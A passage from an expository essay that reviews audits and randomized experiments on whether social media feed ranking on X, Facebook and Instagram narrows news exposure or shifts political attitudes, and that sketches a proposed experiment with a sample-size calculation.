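Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, seem to contradict Wang and colleagues. They ran 120 accounts on X for six weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Some followed only left-leaning outlets and Democrats, some only right-leaning outlets and Republicans, some a mixture, and some nobody. More than half of the posts in these accounts' For You feeds came from strangers. The left-wing strangers X promoted to left-leaning accounts appeared about 37 per cent more in those accounts' feeds than in the mixed accounts' feeds, and the equivalent figure on the right was 30 per cent. The feeds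 of accounts that followed nobody contained more from the right than from the left.

Ye and colleagues think X may have moved away from promoting moderate content since the earlier audits. That is possible, but the two studies also made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared recommended posts with posts from accounts the same person followed, while Ye and colleagues compared the strangers recommended to partisans with those recommended to people with mixed tastes. An account that follows 14 sources on the left gets almost nothing from the right on its Following feed, so recommended strangers would add some variety even if most of them were on the left.

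The most direct comparison of friends and algorithms is an earlier audit by Duskin's team, which used the same kind of accounts to compare two ways of choosing whom to follow. Half of the accounts followed people whom their existing contacts had retweeted, and the other half followed suggestions from Twitter's "Who to Follow" box. The networks that grew from contacts' retweets were more politically uniform and more likely to share misleading stories about the election. This is only weak evidence because the audit used so few accounts, but it agrees with Conover and colleagues' finding that people hardly ever retweet across the party divide.

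This evidence doesn't show what ranking by interactions adds. Duskin's and Ye's teams used accounts that never liked, retweeted or mentioned anyone, to isolate the effect of following. An account that liked one friend's posts thirty times a month might get a narrower feed from either friends or recommendation algorithms.

### Where the narrowing comes from

The audits suggest that Pariser's filter bubble is real but usually smaller than the narrowing caused by people's choice of contacts. The distinction matters because users can do different things about each:

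| | Network-based ranking | Popularity ranking | Recommender ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What narrows the news | Contacts resemble the user, and weighting favours the most congenial of them | Early likes and common tastes put the same few stories in front of everyone | The model repeats what the user reacted to before, though it can also bring in outsiders |
| Who causes it | Mostly the user, with help from friend suggestions and the designers' weights | The crowd, especially its first voters | The company, which decides what to predict, and the user's past reactions |
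| Can the user see it? | Partly: the list of contacts is visible, but the weights and the missing articles are not | Mostly: everyone gets the same list, often with the counts beside it | Hardly, except by comparing the feed with one ordered by time |
| How to undo it | Follow different people, and count contacts equally | Stop using early likes to set the order, or give each user a personal page | Change the weights, or switch to a feed of followed accounts |

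Switching to a feed of followed accounts removes the narrowing caused by the algorithm but not the narrowing caused by the user's choice of accounts. In Wang and colleagues' trial, the switch led to more news from more one-sided sources. The feed also needs to change before the user follows a wider range of accounts, because ranking by interactions can hide new ones. If Marta starts following Gus, a feed ordered by time will show her his next post about the road closure. A feed ranked by interactions will start him at zero, below Ben's 30, and she may never see enough of his posts to like any of them.

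## Whether a narrower feed changes what people believe

Suppose Gus's posts rank too low for Marta to see, and for six months she reads only her four cycling friends' posts about the road closure. Critics of interaction-based ranking expect her to become more certain that the closure is right and to think worse of drivers. This last step in the echo-chamber argument is the hardest to test, because people with firm views also choose one-sided feeds. Comparing Marta with someone who reads both sides can't separate the effect of her feed from the reason she has it. Researchers therefore change the feeds of randomly chosen people, leave the others alone, and ask both groups the same questions.

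The largest trials of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, as part of the project by academics and Meta that also produced the segregation figures for 208 million users.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, made people's feeds less one-sided and looked for a change in their views. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and included 23,377 volunteers. For about half of them, Facebook pushed down everything from friends, pages and groups that its software placed on the volunteer's own political side, holiday photographs included. The mix of posts changed a good deal:

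| Source of the posts people saw | Normal feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Own political side | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

After the election, the researchers compared the two groups on eight measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and found no measurable difference on any of them. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. People who had started with the most one-sided feeds showed no measurable difference either.

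This is strong evidence against the idea that a one-sided Facebook feed was keeping people's opinions in place, but political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of what the median user saw. For someone who sees 267 posts a day, that is about 18 political posts, of which perhaps ten come from their own side. Cutting those ten by a third removes about three posts a day, though this estimate is rough because it mixes medians and averages. The volunteers had also used Facebook for years, had television and families to listen to, and were in the middle of a bitter campaign.

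For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced the number of like-minded posts people saw instead of increasing it. They warn that showing people more of these posts might polarise them, even though showing fewer did not make them less polarised. Ranking news by a user's interactions would show that user more like-minded posts.

The volunteers became more likely to react to each like-minded post they still saw, and less likely to react to each post from the other side. A ranking system that rewarded a high rate of likes would therefore have tended to bring the like-minded posts back.

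### A feed without reshares

When Ben reshares an article on Facebook, it can appear in Marta's feed even if she doesn't follow the person who wrote it. A reshare works like a retweet, and network-based ranking counts it as an endorsement. The 2020 trial most relevant to ranking by friends is therefore Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, which removed all reshares from some volunteers' feeds for three months but left friends' own posts. This removed a whole channel between friends, while the like-minded trial had only diluted what friends supplied.

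The volunteers saw much less political news, clicked less on partisan news, and saw less from untrustworthy sources (nearly a third less, according to R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions*). They ended up knowing less about current events, though Guess and colleagues are unsure how far this applies to Facebook users in general. Their opinions and level of polarisation did not change significantly.

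The drop in untrustworthy material fits the complaints in internal Facebook memos about misinformation among reshares. The drop in knowledge fits the Twitter study in which friends passed on articles that people hadn't chosen for themselves. Friends' endorsements evidently carried both real news and untrustworthy material, and losing both left people less informed but no less polarised. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports a French trial in which people who deactivated their accounts during the 2022 presidential election also knew less about politics, though they felt better.

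The reshare trial treated reshares from close friends and distant acquaintances alike, so it can't show what would happen if a feed kept only the reshares from close friends. Weighting by interaction tries to do roughly that.

### The chronological feed and Facebook's emergency changes

The same team tested a third change in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), replacing the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram with posts in chronological order. Volunteers spent far less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The change again had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes within three months. This result applies to existing users who switched from a company's predictions to a list of contacts' posts, about the plainest form of network-based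 ranking.

Some readers took the trial as a defence of Facebook's algorithm because the ranked feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy material than the chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they*, object that the ranked feed was unusual. Around the election Meta made 63 emergency changes, some meant to hold back false claims of voter fraud, and the trial's report didn't mention them. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 per cent from 3 November.

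Of the trial's 91 days, 51 came after the drop began. If the 24 per cent drop applied to the trial's own measure on those days only, the ranked feed would normally have had about 32 per cent less untrustworthy material than the chronological one, rather than 41 per cent less. The two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, so this is only a guide, but it suggests that the objection makes the effect smaller without reversing it. The journal Science published the critique with an editorial and a reply from the original researchers, according to Courthouse News.

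The emergency changes also make the null results on opinions harder to interpret. In the chronological trial, they reduced misinformation only in the ranked feeds. In the other two trials, both groups had ranked feeds, so the changes presumably reached everyone and left less misinformation for the treatments to remove. Outsiders can't check this properly because Meta has never published the exact timing and effect of most of the 63 changes.

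*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, reports a fourth trial from the project. The researchers removed posts by repeat spreaders of falsehoods from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70 per cent, but none of ten outcomes changed, including belief in false claims and trust in the media. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, notes in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that this came to about three posts out of 250 a day on Facebook, in a feed that Meta had already cleaned. He adds that 12 of the 30 researchers were current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text.

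### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the 2020 trials removed something from the feeds of people who had used Facebook's ranking for years. If a feed had already changed someone's mind, three months without it might not reverse the change. The experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026) could test for this because some participants had not been using the algorithm.

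Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they recruited 4,965 active US users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay for about seven weeks on either For You or Following, chosen at random. About three-quarters had been using For You, the default, and the rest had opted for Following. The trial therefore turned the algorithm on for some people and off for others:

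| After seven weeks | Stayed on Following | Switched to For You | Stayed on For You | Switched to Following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

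Turning the algorithm on moved people to the right on all three opinions, to about where regular For You users already were, but turning it off did not move people back. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. The feed did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party. Views on a current investigation seem to change more easily than party loyalty.

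Opinions shifted in the same direction as the feed's content, towards conservative views. Compared with Following, For You showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists, and conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. Most of the change in opinions came from Republicans and independents. In expert reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome argues that the algorithm promoted whatever drew engagement, which happened to be more conservative in that place and year. If so, the same design could push people leftwards elsewhere.

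There are two possible explanations for why switching the algorithm off had no effect. Gauthier and colleagues stress that people kept the accounts they had begun to follow while the algorithm was on, so those accounts kept supplying posts to the chronological feed. The other explanation is that the people who had turned down the default differed from the rest. They were older, better educated and more interested in news, and may have differed in ways nobody measured. Reweighting the two groups to match on background did not remove the asymmetry, but it can't rule out differences in personality.

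The evidence on followed accounts is also more limited than the evidence on opinions. Only about half of the participants let the researchers see whom they followed. Among those whose algorithm was switched from off to on, the rise from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent amounts to about ten people.

### How a recommender can pick someone's trusted contacts

Even so, the idea is a problem for network-based ranking. Suppose Marta tries For You for seven weeks, and it shows her a campaigner who writes furious posts against cars. She follows him, likes eight of his posts and then returns to a feed ranked by interactions, like Polidoxa's. He enters that feed with a score of 8, above Carla with 6. By the system's scoring, he is now one of the people Marta trusts most, but the score doesn't reflect that a company's software introduced them.

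Gauthier and colleagues found signs of this in a smaller group who ran a browser extension. They looked at what people's Following feeds would contain after the trial, whichever feed they had been using. Conservative accounts supplied 60 per cent more of the posts for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had stayed off it.

The problem that Messing conceded about Facebook's friend suggestions is wider on X, where the recommended posts themselves seem to change whom people follow. A designer who wanted a cleaner signal could record how each connection began and give less weight to those that started with a recommendation.

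### Following outlets from the other side

A person can also widen the network on purpose. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tested this with 37,494 American Facebook users in February and March 2018, just after Facebook changed its formula. At the end of a survey, a third of them could subscribe with one click to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and another third to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. The rest got no offer. About half of those with an offer subscribed to at least one outlet, and after that Levy did not intervene in Facebook's ranking or in what participants did.

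People read what turned up in their feeds, even when it came from the other side. Over the next two weeks, the news sites visited by the two groups differed in slant by 14 per cent of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey, and their political opinions had not changed. But the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties was slightly smaller among those offered the other side's outlets than among those offered their own side's. The difference was 0.58 degrees on a 100-degree scale, or 0.96 for those who subscribed because of the offer. The same gap grew by between 3.8 and 10.5 degrees in the United States from 1996 to 2016.

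An effect this small is compatible with the 2020 result. It is 0.03 standard deviations on Levy's index of party feeling, and the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out on all their measures is four times as large.

Levy's last finding bears on what would happen if Marta followed Gus. People who subscribed to outlets from the other side saw substantially fewer posts from their new subscriptions than people who subscribed to outlets from their own side. Facebook's ranking showed them fewer of these posts, probably because it predicted interest from past behaviour. Following a wider range of sources made people a little warmer towards the other party, but a ranking based on their earlier reactions took away part of that benefit.

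### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that changed the tone of people's feeds, whereas Levy changed whom they heard from. Over ten days in the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X with a browser extension that reordered their For You feed. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

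People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), while those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). The intervals only just exclude zero, but the effects are in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause. Piccardi and colleagues say each effect is about as large as three years of the long-run change in American party feeling. The final survey was the day after the trial ended, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a smaller combined effect over six months, on a slightly different measure.

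The amount of hostility each trial removed may partly explain why a week on X had an effect that three months on Facebook didn't. Cutting like-minded sources on Facebook meant people saw about one fewer uncivil post a day. On X, where the researchers had picked users with plenty of politics in their feeds, the extension pushed down an average of 85 hostile posts a day, although the median was 22.

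If that is the reason, Marta's feelings about drivers depend more on whether Ben insults them than on whether he agrees with her. An interaction signal doesn't measure insults, so if she liked posts more often from a friend who calls drivers selfish than from one who explains the bus timetable, it would rank the first friend higher.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these trials compares the ranking rules in dispute. In the Facebook trials, the ranked feeds mixed friendship with thousands of other signals. X's For You differs from Following in both the order of posts and whose posts appear. Levy changed subscriptions, and Piccardi and colleagues changed tone. Chen's team compared network votes with other ways of picking links, but asked only whether people found the links interesting. No published field experiment seems to have ranked the same news by interactions for some people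 and by popularity for others, then measured what they believed.

Such an experiment would need a common pool of articles for each user, made up of what their contacts shared and what was popular across the platform. Researchers would then assign people at random to one of four orders:

| Group | What sets the order | Marta's top story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total reactions across the platform | Columnist's attack |
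| 2 | Number of contacts who shared the article | Traffic analysis |
| 3 | The same, weighted by interactions counted before the trial | Cycling blog |
| 4 | The same, with the weights updated every day | Cycling blog at first, then whatever her new likes favour |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of ranking news by contacts' activity instead of the crowd's. Groups 2 and 3 differ only in the weighting, and groups 3 and 4 differ only in the feedback loop, which critics fear most and no field trial has isolated.

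The sample would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group. For a shift like the one on X, 0.12, that is about 1,100. For one as small as Levy's, 0.03, it is about 17,400. Asking the same questions before the trial helps, because researchers can then allow for where each person started. If the earlier answers correlate with the later ones at 0.8, the number needed falls by 64 per cent, to about 6,300 per group or 25,000 in all. That is close to the size of the like-minded trial on Facebook.

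The study should also include at least some people who have just joined, because past recommendations have already shaped existing users' networks. Friends pass articles to each other, so if Marta and Ben were in different groups, she would see some of the articles from his feed. Assigning whole circles of friends to the same group would limit this but require even more participants.

The researchers should measure knowledge and trust as well as opinions. A quiz could include facts that are awkward for each side, such as the accident figures for cyclists and the six-month limit on the closure. The researchers could also ask people whether they would believe a named outlet that none of their contacts reads. That would measure distrust of outsiders more directly than the 2020 project's general question about trust in the media.

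None of this strictly requires a platform's permission. Researchers could use a browser extension to reorder feeds on a computer, as Piccardi and colleagues did, or build a feed on Bluesky, as Greenwood and Garg did, though Bluesky's users may not be typical. But groups 3 and 4 might narrow what people see, which Nyhan and colleagues deliberately avoided. Their trial had a rule for stopping early if it began to affect people's welfare much more than expected, and this trial would need the same rule.
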